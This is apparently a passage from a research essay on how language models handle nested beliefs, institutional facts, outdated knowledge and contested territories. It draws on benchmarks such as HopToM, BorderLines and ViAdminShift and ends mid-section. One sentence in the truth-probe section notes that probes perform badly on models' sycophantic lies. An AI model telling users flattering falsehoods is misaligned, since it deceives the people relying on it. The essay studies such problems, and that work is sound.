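To measure deeper reasoning, You and colleagues built a benchmark called HopToM. Before writing any text, they decided who would learn what, and when, so that every layer of each main question depends on a different event. The stories include secret observation, lies, honest mistakes and people who are present but not paying attention. The benchmark has 1,000 main questions, 200 for each order from one to five, and 800 control questions that allow shortcuts. All the questions come from ten basic plots with varied names, settings and wording, so the sample is less diverse than its size suggests.

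They tested GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had to write their own answers without extended thinking. They also gave three of the stories to 20 people, who could not reread a story while answering.

| Order | Average of the four models | GPT-6 Sol | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73.5% | 92.0% | 58.3% |
| 2 | 44.6% | 62.0% | 31.7% |
| 3 | 43.6% | 58.5% | 58.3% |
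| 4 | 20.0% | 32.5% | 6.7% |
| 5 | 21.9% | 36.0% | 11.7% |

The human scores don't show that the models are better than people at this, because the participants had to remember every event after one reading, whereas a model can attend to the whole story as it answers. With only 20 people and three stories, the odd rise at third order may be due to chance. The human results are more useful for comparing kinds of question. At fourth order, people answered 41.7% of the control questions correctly but only 6.7% of the questions without shortcuts.

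GPT-6 Sol showed a smaller difference in the same direction. The other three models also did badly on the fourth-order controls, so the number of separate events can't be the only reason for their low scores. They may find long stories full of lies and corrections hard to follow, since even their first-order accuracy was only 60 to 72.5%.

With extended thinking, the models' average at fourth order rose from 20.0% to 60.5%. When Claude Opus 5.5 could choose from seven options, its accuracy on 900 main and control questions rose from 34.0% to 92.4%. You et al. warn that options provide cues and let a model eliminate wrong answers. But the wrong options came from states mentioned in the story and could include the answer to a shallower question, so elimination is unlikely to explain all of such a large rise. Claude's written answers probably understate what it can work out. Options hardly helped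 GPT-6 Sol (55.4% to 58.3%) and made DeepSeek-V4-Pro slightly worse.

The 20.0% is therefore a fair estimate of how these models perform when they have to answer immediately, but not of how well they can perform with time to reason. The immediate answer matters more for research on truth probes, because a probe reads activations before the model has written any reasoning.

### Stopping one layer short

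In the ferry story, a model that incorrectly answers "What does Ann think Ben thinks Cara thinks?" often says "beads", which is what Ann thinks Ben thinks. You et al. found this pattern in two open models. On fourth-order questions, 75% of Gemma 4 31B's wrong answers and 50% of Qwen3-32B's were correct answers to a lower-order question.

To find out which parts of the story these answers depended on, they stopped the model from attending to one paragraph at a time and measured how much less probable its answer became. For Qwen3's correct answers, hiding the paragraph with the deciding event lowered the log-probability by 12.1 on average, which corresponds to making the answer about 180,000 times less probable. Hiding a paragraph that settled only a shallower layer lowered it by 0.2. For answers that stopped at a shallower layer, hiding the paragraph that settled that layer had the largest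 effect in 90% of cases, and hiding the one with the deciding event made almost no difference. The results for Gemma were similar.

These models thus retrieved the right kind of information for the wrong chain of people. You et al. also patched activations in third-order questions and found that information about each named person went directly from that person's name to the final token, without passing through the other names. This fits better with a model that gathers the names and searches for a matching event than with one that builds Ann's view of Ben's view of Cara step by step, although You et al. say their results don't rule out nested representations in between.

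Models do much better if they only have to record what happens. In the HopTrace method, the model reads the story once and writes a list of events. Each entry gives the new information, who received it, who knew they had received it, and whose own belief changed. An ordinary program then searches the list separately for each layer of belief and returns the answer.

Without extended thinking, HopTrace raised average accuracy to 70.3% at fourth order and 81.0% at fifth, compared with 48.3% and 42.5% for the best of the other prompting methods. With extended thinking, the models averaged 83.2% at fourth order and 85.8% at fifth when they used HopTrace, compared with 60.5% and 57.9% when they answered directly. Accuracy fell by an average of 23.5 percentage points when You and colleagues replaced the order of awareness in the records with a plain list of who was involved. On a set of 90 questions,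 the program answered 73.1% correctly from the models' records and 100% from records with no mistakes, so the errors came from how the models had recorded the story.

HopTrace's success shows that models can often extract who learned what, even when they fail to combine that information. It doesn't show that the nested belief exists anywhere in the model's activations, because the program, not the model, computes it. A probe trained to find "what Ann thinks Ben thinks Cara thinks" might fail even on a model whose records of who learned what are perfect.

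### Public announcements and secret doubts

None of these experiments was about institutions, so connecting effective order to institutional facts is an inference. Many institutional facts begin with a public event, such as a parliament publishing a law, a president taking the oath on television, or a central bank announcing a new note. These events work like Lewis's A*. If everyone in Velmora hears a broadcast announcing that the five-mark coin is now money, that broadcast determines what Ann thinks, what she thinks Ben thinks, and every layer beyond that. A question about these beliefs therefore has an effective order of 1, however many layers it includes.

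A model could therefore track most institutional facts even if it handles nested beliefs poorly. It would need to register that a public event took place and what it changed. A truth probe's correct classification of "this note is legal tender" is no evidence that the model reasons deeply about other minds. We also have no reason to expect the probe to fail because the model scores low on HopToM.

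Secret doubts, by contrast, raise the effective order to 2. Suppose every shopkeeper in Velmora has privately lost faith in the coin but thinks the others still trust it. Each still takes it because she expects to be able to spend it. People still treat the coin as money in practice, so they accept it by the working definition, and "The coin counts as money" remains true. The order rises because an earlier public event now determines what Ann thinks Ben thinks, while a later private one determines what Ann herself thinks. If one shopkeeper admits her doubts in the crowded market and the others nod, that single event determines all the layers again, and the coin may lose its value the same day.

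Deeply nested beliefs about other people's beliefs matter more to whether an institutional fact will last than to whether it holds now. If all of a leader's ministers secretly want her gone, she is still the leader. Whether she will be next week depends on what each minister expects the others to do, and what the others do depends on what they expect from their own colleagues.

Ariel Rubinstein's electronic mail game, a famous problem in game theory, shows how far this can go. Lederman presents a slightly simplified version, and the ministers here are an added illustration. Ruth and Carl must each decide whether to denounce the leader. There is a 50% chance that the army has abandoned her. If it has and both ministers denounce her, each gains 1. A minister who denounces her loses 2 if the other stays silent or the army is loyal. A minister who stays silent always gets 0.

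Only Ruth finds out what the army has done. If it has abandoned the leader, her phone automatically sends Carl a message. His phone confirms it, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a 10% chance of getting lost. Each minister sees only how many messages their own phone has sent.

If Carl's phone has sent nothing, either the army is loyal (probability 0.5) or it isn't and Ruth's first message got lost (0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05). The chance that it is loyal is 0.5/0.55 ≈ 0.91, and in that case Ruth will certainly stay silent. The most Carl can expect from speaking out is:

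0.91 × (−2) + 0.09 × 1 = −1.73

So he stays silent. Now suppose Ruth's phone has sent exactly one message. Either that message got lost (0.1) or Carl's reply did (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09). The chance that Carl heard nothing, and will therefore stay silent, is 0.1/0.19 ≈ 0.53. The most Ruth can expect from speaking out is:

0.53 × (−2) + 0.47 × 1 = −0.59

She stays silent too, although she knows that the army has gone. The same calculation applies to Carl after one message, to Ruth after two, and so on, so no number of confirmations is enough. If someone had told them both about the army while they sat at the same table, speaking out would have been rational for each of them if they expected the other to do the same.

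Lederman gives several reasons not to treat this as a model of real life. If the phones were certain to stop after a fixed number of messages, Ruth and Carl could rationally act together. They could also do so after finitely many messages if they only had to be confident enough about each other, rather than certain. Many people find it obvious that two ministers with a dozen confirmations each should go ahead, which may show that the theory's assumptions about rationality are wrong. Real conspirators probably need two or three layers of belief, with considerable confidence at each.

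A version of the acceptance test could use this contrast. Every shopkeeper in Velmora doubts the coin in both versions of a story. In one, they all keep quiet and continue to accept it, each thinking that she is the only doubter. In the other, they admit their doubts to each other and agree to refuse the coin from then on. The reading for "Most shopkeepers in Velmora doubt the coin" should be high in both. The reading for "In Velmora, the coin now counts as money" should stay high in the version with private doubts and fall in the version with the agreement. If it falls equally in both, the model is treating private opinion as acceptance. To test whether the model also represents beliefs about other people's beliefs, the experimenter could add the statement "Most shopkeepers in Velmora think that the others trust the coin", which is true only while they keep quiet.

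## Honesty about facts that hold by convention

Detecting a chatbot's lies, which is one hope for truth probes, takes more than telling true statements from false ones, because a chatbot can say something false without lying or deceive someone with a true statement. Both happen easily with institutional facts, because sentences like "she is the minister" usually leave out the country, the date and the rules that make them true.

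### Lies, misleading truths and mistakes

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of lying, which is telling another person something one believes to be false, intending them to believe it. By this definition, a lie can turn out to be true, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's story *The Wall*. A prisoner tells his guards that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery. He thinks the comrade is somewhere else, but the guards find him in the cemetery.

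Suppose a minister's resignation took effect at nine this morning, but nobody has announced it. At ten, a visitor asks whether she is still the minister.

| Speaker | Reply | Type of reply |
|---|---|---|
| Her secretary, who typed the resignation letter | "She is the minister" | Lie |
| A journalist who hasn't heard the news | "She is the minister" | Honest mistake |
| The secretary again | "She chaired the ministry's meeting yesterday" | True but misleading |
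| A rival who is making up a rumour | "She has resigned" | Lie that happens to be true |

Philosophers disagree about whether misleading someone is any better than lying to them. Jennifer Saul argues that in general it is not. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said*, she compares the person who misleads to a mugger, who is no less guilty if the victim wandered through a dangerous area with a bulging wallet. The reviewer replies that the cases differ because the misled listener draws the false conclusion. Leth (2022) goes further in *Lying and Misleading in Context*, arguing that there is no good reason to distinguish lying from misleading at all.

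Saul's view seems right for the visitor, who leaves with the same false belief either way. But the distinction between lying and misleading still matters for anyone checking a chatbot, because they can compare a lie with the evidence, whereas every sentence in a misleading answer may be true.

### Why a standard for machines might rest on truth

The secretary and the journalist say the same words, but only one of them is lying, because their beliefs differ. It is hard to establish what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) distinguish an honest system, which states what it believes, from a truthful one, which avoids stating falsehoods. They propose holding AI systems to a truthfulness standard, partly because outsiders can check a statement without knowing what the system believes.

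A standard based on belief would also reward what they call strategic delusion. A bank could train its chatbot on material that wrongly describes its accounts as insured. The chatbot would then count as honest when it told customers their savings were safe.

No system can avoid every falsehood, so Evans and colleagues focus on preventing "negligent falsehoods", which are statements that are unacceptably likely to be false when the system could feasibly have known this. A model that finished training last year can't know that a minister resigned this morning, but it could take into account that ministers change and that its information stops at a certain date. It might therefore be negligent for the model to say "she is the minister" instead of "she was the minister in June 2025", which would be true.

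This standard requires somebody to decide what is true, and Evans and colleagues warn that political interests could capture the institutions that do so. A rule against falsehoods also does not prohibit the secretary's remark that the minister chaired a meeting yesterday.

### What "the drinking age is 18" leaves out

"The drinking age is 18" is true in England and false in Chicago, where it is 21. It was true in New York in 1980 but isn't now. Even in England, 18 is the age for buying alcohol, and a 16-year-old may drink beer with a meal in a pub if an accompanying adult buys it. To check the sentence, a reader therefore has to know which community and time it refers to, and whether it is about buying alcohol or drinking it.

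Saul's theory of lying covers sentences that need completing, such as "Charla's had enough," which is neither true nor false until the context settles what she has had enough of. When several completions are acceptable, Saul counts the speaker as lying only if the speaker believes all of them are false. If "the drinking age is 18" is this kind of sentence, saying it to a 19-year-old Londoner who is about to fly to Chicago wouldn't be a lie, because the speaker believes it is true of England, even though the Londoner could get in trouble for ordering a beer in Chicago.

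Whether a reply is a lie also depends on the question it answers. In *Lying and Misleading in Discourse*, Stokke imagines Larry, who has written a book about cats and whose book club has assigned him a book about logic. Larry says, "My book is about logic." If Norma has asked what the book he wrote is about, this is a lie. If she has asked whether he knows a lot about logic, Stokke thinks it is only misleading, because Larry can still claim that he meant the assigned book. Likewise, if the Londoner asks "What is the drinking age in Chicago?", the reply "The drinking age is 18" is about Chicago, so anyone who gives it knowing the law there is lying.

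Leaving out a condition is harmless if the listener will supply the right one, or if the statement is true whichever one they supply. A London barman can tell a customer that the drinking age is 18 because both are thinking of English law. The omission misleads when the listener is likely to supply a condition that makes the statement false. In Saul's best-known example, the missing condition is a time. When Bill Clinton said of Monica Lewinsky, "There is no improper relationship", the present tense may have made the statement true, but the statement suggested that there had never been one.

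Chatbots are at a disadvantage here because they often don't know where the user is or what the user plans to do. Naming the country takes two or three words and removes most of the risk.

### Tomatoes in botany and customs law

The missing condition can also be a purpose. In 1886 John Nix and his partners imported tomatoes from the West Indies. The customs collector in New York, Edward Hedden, charged them the 10% duty on vegetables. Fruit was free of duty, so they sued to get their money back.

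The US Supreme Court ruled against them in 1893. In its opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, the court accepted that "botanically speaking" a tomato is the fruit of a vine, as are cucumbers, squashes, beans and peas. But buyers and sellers call all of these vegetables, and people eat them with the main part of dinner rather than as dessert. The court applied this ordinary meaning because two experienced traders had testified that the words had no special meaning in their business. The trial judge had been even more explicit about whose usage counted, tying the popular meaning of "vegetable" to "this particular community" in Counsel Stack's text of *Nix v. Hedden*.

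The botanical classification of tomatoes is compatible with the court's. It is a brute fact that a tomato develops from a flower and contains the seeds, and an institutional fact that tomatoes counted as vegetables under the US tariff of 1883. "Tomatoes are vegetables" could be read as a claim about either classification. It is harmless in a recipe, but "tomatoes are fruit" would have misled an importer asking what duty he owed.

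The same gap affects the data used to train probes. Marks and Tegmark label "Tomatoes are not actually a vegetable" as true, which assumes the botanical sense of "vegetable". If a model's activations place the sentence among the false ones, this could reflect how cooks and customs officers use the word rather than an error about tomatoes.

### Outdated offices and maps

Researchers have measured how models respond to questions that leave out the date. The clearest case comes from Vietnam, which reduced its 63 provinces to 34 on 1 July 2025. The rural commune of Ngọc Long, for example, kept its name and location, but its province changed from Hà Giang to Tuyên Quang.

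*ViAdminShift* (Phan and Nguyen, 2026) tested 67 models and found at least 20 that had learned about the reform. When asked plain questions about old addresses, 14 of these 20 models gave only the new province at most 11% of the time. Adding a date to the question raised this rate to as much as 100%, depending on the model. An old address may suggest the old map, which could explain part of the result. But users would still have received outdated answers from models that had learned the current ones.

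The placement of the date also mattered. In a smaller follow-up with 80 addresses, Phan and Nguyen put the current date in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the user's question. With reasoning off, 10 of 12 models still gave only the old province for 68 to 100% of the addresses. With reasoning on and an "as of" date in the question itself, seven of eight models never gave only the old province. A developer who supplies the date only in the system prompt therefore can't assume the model will apply it.

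Models show a milder version of the problem with office-holders. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, collected 8,746 changes of position, such as one head of government or chief executive succeeding another. They tested four small open models and kept only the cases in which a model gave the newer name a reasonable probability when the question included a date. In 4 to 10% of these cases, the models preferred the old name without the date but the new name with it. The rate was highest for heads of state, at 7 to 24%.

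It is unclear whether such an answer is a mistake or something closer to a lie. The model has learned the right name, but nothing suggests that it gives the old one to deceive. A standard based on truth doesn't require settling this question, because the answer is false either way, and a date would usually have prevented the error.

Outdated law causes similar errors. Phan and Nguyen cite an earlier benchmark of Vietnamese law, VLegal-Bench, on which models chose superseded legislation over laws from 2024 and 2025.

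The questions about addresses and office-holders all name the place or organisation, so they don't show what models do when a question leaves out the jurisdiction. To test that, researchers could ask "Can a 19-year-old buy beer?" after messages in which the user mentions living in Leeds or Chicago. They could then count how often the answer names a country, and how often it names the right one.

### Neither fictions nor facts of nature

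An answer can give the right date and country and still misdescribe the kind of fact involved. One error is to treat conventions as unreal, as in "money is only a fiction". Money, debts and evictions all depend on what people accept, but a tenant who considers money a fiction still owes rent.

The opposite error is to treat conventions as fixed by nature, for example by saying that people "become adults at 18" as though their bodies changed on that birthday. People make this mistake too. *The Participation Game* (Kennedy and Phillips, 2023) summarises the sociologists Peter Berger and Thomas Luckmann's argument that children encounter institutions as a given reality, much like the natural world. Most text states conventions as flatly as it states facts about nature, so a language model could plausibly learn the same confusion.

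Two questions distinguish the errors. They concern a country where adulthood legally begins at 18 and a resident, Sam, who thinks it should begin at 16.

| View of the age of adulthood | Does Sam's opinion change when he legally becomes an adult? | Would it change if parliament and the courts adopted 20? |
|---|---|---|
| It is only a fiction | Yes | Yes |
| Nature fixes it | No | No |
| It is an institutional fact | No | Yes |

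A chatbot that answers "no" and then "yes" may still call the age of adulthood a fiction in casual conversation. "Fiction" would be a poor choice of word, but it wouldn't show that the chatbot had misunderstood the institution. Its practical advice would be better evidence of what it understands, such as what it tells a tenant who has decided that his debts aren't real.

### Saying so and making it so

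A registrar who says "you are now married" at the end of a valid ceremony helps make it true, much as officials can make a note legal tender by declaring it so. If a couple ask a chatbot to marry them and it produces the same words, they are still unmarried. The law specifies who may conduct a wedding and what else has to happen, and a chatbot's reply doesn't meet those conditions. For the same reason, a chatbot can't make someone a minister by telling them they have the job. The philosopher J. L. Austin called such failed attempts "misfires".

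When a chatbot pronounces a couple married, the declaration misfires, but it isn't obviously a lie, since the traditional definition of lying requires a statement and the chatbot's words may be part of a game. But if the couple take the ceremony seriously, the words will mislead them about whether they are legally married. The chatbot could reply honestly by playing along and adding that the wedding has no legal effect.

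These limits come from rules that people accept and can change. A ticket machine creates a valid train ticket because the railway has agreed to honour what it prints. An employer could likewise decide that the shifts its software assigns are the official ones.

Without such a rule, a machine's statement can have legal consequences without becoming true. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after its chatbot wrongly told him he could claim a bereavement discount after travelling. The airline owed him money because the answer was a negligent misrepresentation, not because it had changed the fare rules.

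### Whether repeated answers could change a convention

A single chatbot answer can't change the law, but millions of similar answers might affect what people accept. Kennedy and Phillips argue that AI systems could help shape the categories people use, even when everyone knows the systems are machines. To test this, Kennedy and Phillips propose a party game in which players name, for example, a food beginning with "f", argue over doubtful answers and settle them by majority vote. They report no results, so the paper doesn't show that this influence happens.

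*Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) describes an experiment on groups of 24 copies of the same language model. The copies met in random pairs, and each chose one of ten letters, gaining points if its partner chose the same one and losing points if not. Each copy could see only its own last five meetings. With three of the four models, the whole group had settled on one letter by about the fifteenth round, although nobody had told the copies that they belonged to a group.

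The researchers then added copies that always chose the same alternative letter. Once there were enough of these copies, the rest of the group switched to that letter. Ashery and colleagues also cite an experiment with people in which a committed minority of about 25% was enough to make the group switch.

Like a committed minority, a widely used chatbot keeps giving much the same answer however people respond. But no humans took part in Ashery and colleagues' experiment, and the copies of the model had no reason to prefer one letter except to match their partners. The experiment is good evidence that models can form conventions among themselves, but very weak evidence that their answers change what people accept.

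The influence would probably be strongest where no authority decides what is correct, as with the meanings of words. If chatbots used a word in a new sense and enough people copied them, the new sense would become correct. The influence would be weakest for the law. Ngọc Long would still legally be in Tuyên Quang even if every chatbot went on placing it in Hà Giang, though more people might write the old province on their parcels. Money is somewhere in between, because a false report that shops are refusing a coin could lead shops to refuse it.

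Evans and colleagues worry that truthfulness standards could make beliefs harder to change. A chatbot could also slow changes in convention by rejecting every new usage as an error.

### What a truth probe could add

A truth probe could help distinguish the lying secretary from the mistaken journalist. A model that asserts a false statement may be lying if the probe scores the statement as false, but is more likely mistaken if the probe scores it as true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* is somewhat encouraging because probes trained on simple statements also worked on answers to questions, including questions about a text supplied in the prompt. But probes did badly on sycophantic lies, so such comparisons aren't yet reliable.

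The probe wouldn't flag the secretary's remark about yesterday's meeting, because the remark is true. An experimenter would have to write out the conclusion the visitor is likely to draw, "she is the minister now", and run the probe on that sentence too.

Detecting outdated answers requires a different kind of probe. In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) asked six models with up to 9 billion parameters about heads of government, coaches, chairs and owners. Llama-2, for example, named Tom Wolf as Pennsylvania's governor in 2024, a year after Josh Shapiro had replaced him. Elbadry and colleagues tested whether various methods could identify facts that had changed since a model's training data ended. Burns and colleagues' method had an average AUROC of 0.53, and Azaria and Mitchell's had 0.55.

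This doesn't count against those methods as lie detectors, because a probe that perfectly read what Llama-2 had learned would score "Wolf is the governor" as true.

Elbadry and colleagues then trained a probe to predict directly whether a fact had changed, and it scored between 0.80 and 0.93. It can't have detected the changes themselves, which happened after training, so it must rely on signs that a fact was likely to change. The simplest such sign is how often the position has changed hands before:

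s = 1 − e^(−ρt)

Here ρ is the number of past changes per year and t is the years since the training data ended. For an office that changes hands every four years, ρ is 0.25, so after two years s = 1 − e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.39. On facts that had changed at least once before the cutoff, this formula scored 0.71 and the probe scored 0.91. The activations therefore contain information beyond how often a fact has changed.

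If a developer can use such a signal in a model's activations to tell that an answer is probably out of date, the developer could have the model add a date or look the answer up. If the model instead states the answer without qualification and it turns out to be false, the error is harder to excuse as an honest mistake and may be negligence.

An ordinary truth reading remains ambiguous unless the statement names the relevant community and date. Suppose that a probe gives "the drinking age is 18" a probability of 0.59. The model might be unsure about the law of one country. Or it might know the law everywhere but not which country the sentence is about. If the probe gives the statement 0.95 for England and 0.05 for Chicago, and the model's activations reflect a 60% chance that England is meant, the reading could be:

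0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.59

These numbers are invented, and real activations may not average this neatly. But Hossain and colleagues showed that a date can change the relevant activations. They copied the activation at the last word of a dated question into the undated version of the same question. At the most effective layer, this switched the model's preference from the old office-holder to the new one in 72 to 85% of cases.

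A high reading can also be ambiguous. "Ngọc Long is in Hà Giang" was true for years, so a probe may score it as true because the model has never learned about the reform, or because it has but is still applying the old provincial boundaries. Readings for "in 2024, Ngọc Long was in Hà Giang" and "in 2026, Ngọc Long is in Hà Giang" would help distinguish these cases. A model that had learned about the reform should produce a high reading for the first sentence and a low one for the second.

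## Honesty where acceptance is divided

Naming the country is enough to settle whether "the drinking age is 18" is true, because people in England accept that Chicago has its own law. But it doesn't settle whether "Crimea is part of Russia" is true, because Russia and Ukraine both claim the peninsula and each insists that its own law applies there. Crimea's status is a contested fact, meaning a supposed institutional fact on which the relevant authorities accept incompatible answers.

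A chatbot can still answer honestly, and often briefly, because most of the facts surrounding a contested one are not in dispute.

### Four kinds of disagreement

Two people arguing about Taiwan may disagree about where a ship was, what a document says, who has authority over the island, or what should happen to it.

| Subject of the disagreement | Example | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|
| A brute fact | How far from shore a patrol ship was when it hit a fishing boat | Radar records, damage to the boats, witnesses |
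| What a rule says | Whether the UN resolution that gave China's seat to Beijing also covers Taiwan's status | The text and how states have applied it |
| Which authority's rule applies | Whether Taipei's constitution or Beijing's has force on the island | Nothing that both sides accept |
| Values | Whether Taiwan should unite with China | Moral and political argument, if anything |

The 1971 UN resolution recognised the representatives of the People's Republic of China as China's only lawful representatives at the UN, and it doesn't mention Taiwan. Beijing reads it as confirming that Taiwan belongs to China, while the US government says it decided only who holds China's seat. A chatbot can set out the text, report both readings, and add that the narrower US reading fits the wording better.

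The dispute over authority is harder because the governments in Taipei and Beijing appeal to different constitutions. They could agree on every observable physical fact and on the content of each other's laws, and still disagree about whose law applies.

### When a territory becomes a state

International lawyers have two main theories of statehood. Under the declaratory theory, a state exists once it meets certain conditions, and recognition by other states only acknowledges this. The Montevideo Convention, which a group of American countries signed in 1933, lists four conditions: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. It adds that a state's political existence doesn't depend on recognition. Under the constitutive theory, existing states make a territory a state by recognizing it.

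Statehood is an institutional fact on both theories, but they differ on what states have to accept. On the declaratory theory, states accept general conditions for statehood, and any territory that meets them is a state, much as a banknote lost under the floorboards is still money. On the constitutive theory, other states also have to accept the particular territory as a state, as people have to accept a particular person as prime minister.

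The theories can disagree in either direction. Somaliland broke away from Somalia in 1991, set up its own government, issued a currency and held elections, but no UN member recognised it for more than 30 years. It had a good claim to be a state under the declaratory theory and almost none under the constitutive theory. Somalia had no working central government for most of the 1990s. Under a strict reading of the Montevideo conditions, it would have stopped being a state, but other governments still recognised it and it kept its UN seat.

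Most international lawyers now lean towards the declaratory theory. The constitutive theory doesn't settle how many recognitions are enough, and it seems to imply that an unrecognised territory has no duty under international law to leave its neighbours alone. Northern Cyprus is a difficult case for the declaratory theory. It has a population, a territory and a government, but only Turkey recognises it, and the UN Security Council called its declaration of independence invalid in 1983. Defenders of the theory usually respond by adding the condition that the territory must not have come about through a serious breach of international law.

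### Taiwan, layer by layer

"Is Taiwan a country?" runs together several questions that have plain answers.

| Layer | What a chatbot can state flatly |
|---|---|
| Control | The government in Taipei runs Taiwan and some smaller islands, with its own army, currency and elections. The People's Republic has never governed Taiwan. |
| Taipei's law | The constitution of the Republic of China applies on the island and has never formally given up the mainland. |
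| Beijing's law | The constitution of the People's Republic describes Taiwan as part of its territory, and a law of 2005 provides for the use of force against secession. |
| Recognition | After Nauru switched to Beijing in January 2024, 12 governments recognised the Republic of China: 11 UN members and the Holy See. |
| International bodies | Taiwan isn't in the UN, but it joined the World Trade Organization in 2002 as a separate customs territory. |

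The recognition row needs its date, because governments sometimes switch. The other rows change more slowly.

The sentence "Taiwan is a country", which is in none of these rows, is true by some standards and false by others. Taiwan has about 23 million people, a territory and a government, and it signs trade agreements, so it has a strong case under the Montevideo conditions, though lawyers disagree about what those require. James Crawford, who wrote a standard work on the creation of states, argued that Taiwan wasn't a state because it had never unequivocally claimed to be one separate from China. Under the constitutive theory, it is a state only for the governments that recognise it. Taiwan is a country in the sense that usually matters to travellers, because it has its own passports and border guards.

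A short answer can be honest: "Taiwan governs itself and meets the usual conditions for a state, but most governments don't officially recognise it as one." This would mislead very few readers, whatever they think the answer should be.

### A disputed presidency

Offices can be contested in the same way. In January 2019 Juan Guaidó, the head of Venezuela's National Assembly, declared himself acting president. He argued that the presidency was vacant because Nicolás Maduro's re-election had been illegitimate, and that under the constitution a vacant presidency passed to the head of the assembly. More than 50 governments recognised him, but Maduro kept control of the army and the ministries.

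The dispute reached London because both men had appointed boards to run Venezuela's central bank, which had nearly $2 billion of gold in the Bank of England. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court held that British courts had to accept the British government's recognition of Guaidó. An English judge therefore had to treat Guaidó as president, but a Venezuelan soldier who did the same in Caracas would have risked prison. An answer to "Who is the president of Venezuela?" had to name the standard it used, which wasn't necessary when answering "Whose orders does the Venezuelan army follow?"

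The 2024 election added a dispute about a brute fact. The electoral council declared Maduro the winner but published no results by polling station. The opposition published copies of the printed tally sheets from more than 80% of the voting machines, and these showed its candidate, Edmundo González, winning by about two to one. What the machines printed is a brute fact, even though rules determine what counts as a valid vote. A chatbot that reported only that "both sides claimed victory" would have been accurate but would have left out the best evidence about who had won.

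### One gulf with two names

In January 2025 President Trump ordered US federal agencies to call the Gulf of Mexico the "Gulf of America". Mexico and most other countries kept the old name, and no international body can impose a name. Google Maps began showing the new name to users in the United States, the old one to users in Mexico, and both to users elsewhere.

Unlike Taiwan's status, the Gulf's name doesn't determine who controls what. It is true that the US government calls it the Gulf of America, but "The Gulf of Mexico is now the Gulf of America" omits that the renaming order bound only American agencies.

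### Answers that changed with the language

If a chatbot's choice of standard depends on the language of the question, the user cannot notice that it has chosen one. Li, Haider and Callison-Burch (2023) tested for this in *This Land is {Your, My} Land* with a dataset called BorderLines. They took 251 disputed territories from a Wikipedia list and wrote multiple-choice questions, such as whether Ceuta is a territory of Spain or of Morocco. They asked each question in English and in the languages of the countries claiming the territory, using 49 languages across the dataset.

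For 161 of the territories, the list named a single country in control. Let c be how often a model named that country when asked in its language, and n how often it did so in the other claimants' languages. Their measure of bias is:

bias = (c − n) / n

A model that ignored the language would score 0. Li and colleagues tried several instructions on GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model:

| Instruction | c | n | Bias |
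|---|---|---|---|
| Pick the most likely claimant | 76.9% | 63.2% | 21.6% |
| Answer "as a UN peacekeeper" | 74.6% | 67.7% | 10.2% |
| Answer as a citizen of the claimant country | 80.6% | 60.3% | 33.8% |

The peacekeeper instruction halved the average bias but didn't help everywhere. With the plain instruction, GPT-4 answered "Russia" about Crimea in Russian and "Ukraine" in Ukrainian. With the peacekeeper instruction, it answered "Ukraine" in both. But on the Golan Heights, which Israel controls and most states regard as Syrian, GPT-4 answered "Israel" in both Hebrew and Arabic with the plain instruction, and "Israel" in Hebrew but "Syria" in Arabic with the peacekeeper instruction.

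Li and colleagues argue that rival claims to a territory can't all be right, unlike rival wedding customs. That holds for the claims, since each state claims sole sovereignty. But "Is Crimea a territory of Russia or Ukraine?" could be a question about control or about legal title. "Russia" is a defensible answer to the first and "Ukraine" to the second. GPT-4's answer in Russian added a note that other countries recognise Crimea as Ukrainian, but this didn't affect its score. The experiment is good evidence that language influenced which standard the model applied, but weaker evidence that the model had learned different facts in different languages. Asking separately who governs Crimea and which country most states recognise it as part of would distinguish between these explanations.

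*A Dual-Layered Evaluation of Geopolitical and Cultural Bias in LLMs* (2025) provides a partial test by asking verifiable questions separately from disputable ones about East Asian conflicts. The language effect also extends beyond territory. *Geopolitical Divisions Across Languages in Large Language Models* (2026) found that models judged the war in Ukraine differently depending on the language of the question, even when the prompt didn't assign the model a nationality.

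Some apparent bias is only a tendency to agree with whatever claim is presented. *Mapping Geopolitical Bias in 11 Large Language Models* (Guey, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) removed this effect by testing each model on both a claim and its reverse. In a simplified version of the scoring, agreement scores 1 and disagreement −1, and the model's stance is half the difference between its two scores. A model that agrees both that the United States is more to blame than China and that China is more to blame than the United States gets (1 − 1)/2 = 0. A model that agrees with the first claim and disagrees with the second gets (1 − (−1))/2 = 1. Across 19,712 responses, all 11 models, including those built in the United States, leaned more towards China in Mandarin than in English.

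Ko (2026), in *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models*, asked 17 models ten questions about Taiwan in Chinese and English. The table shows how many answers passed for seven of the models.

| Model | Passed in Chinese | Passed in English |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 10 | 10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 9 | 10 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 8 | 10 |
| Grok 3 | 5 | 6 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 4 | 3 |
| DeepSeek Chat | 5 | 1 |
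| Qwen3 Max | 0 | 0 |

These scores don't measure neutrality. Ko is a member of Taiwan's parliament, and an answer passes only if it acknowledges the sovereignty of the Republic of China. Any answer containing certain phrases, such as "One China principle", fails automatically. A chatbot could therefore fail for accurately reporting Beijing's position in Beijing's own words, but pass if it left that position out.

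The differences between languages are also less certain than Ko suggests. Ko reports bias in 15 of the 17 models, but the full results show a difference in only 12. The only statistically significant gap is DeepSeek Chat's, with a p-value of 0.046. That figure comes from an approximation that is unreliable here because only four questions had different outcomes in the two languages. All four differed in the same direction, and the chance of that is 2 × (1/2)⁴ = 0.125 if each was equally likely to go either way.

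DeepSeek Chat's lower score in English is the reverse of what Guey and colleagues found. Ko speculates that the model's developers tuned it to spread Beijing's views abroad. A simpler possible explanation is that Ko wrote the Chinese questions in traditional characters, which people use in Taiwan but not in most of mainland China. The script may have made the model respond as if to a Taiwanese user.

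### What developers ask of their models

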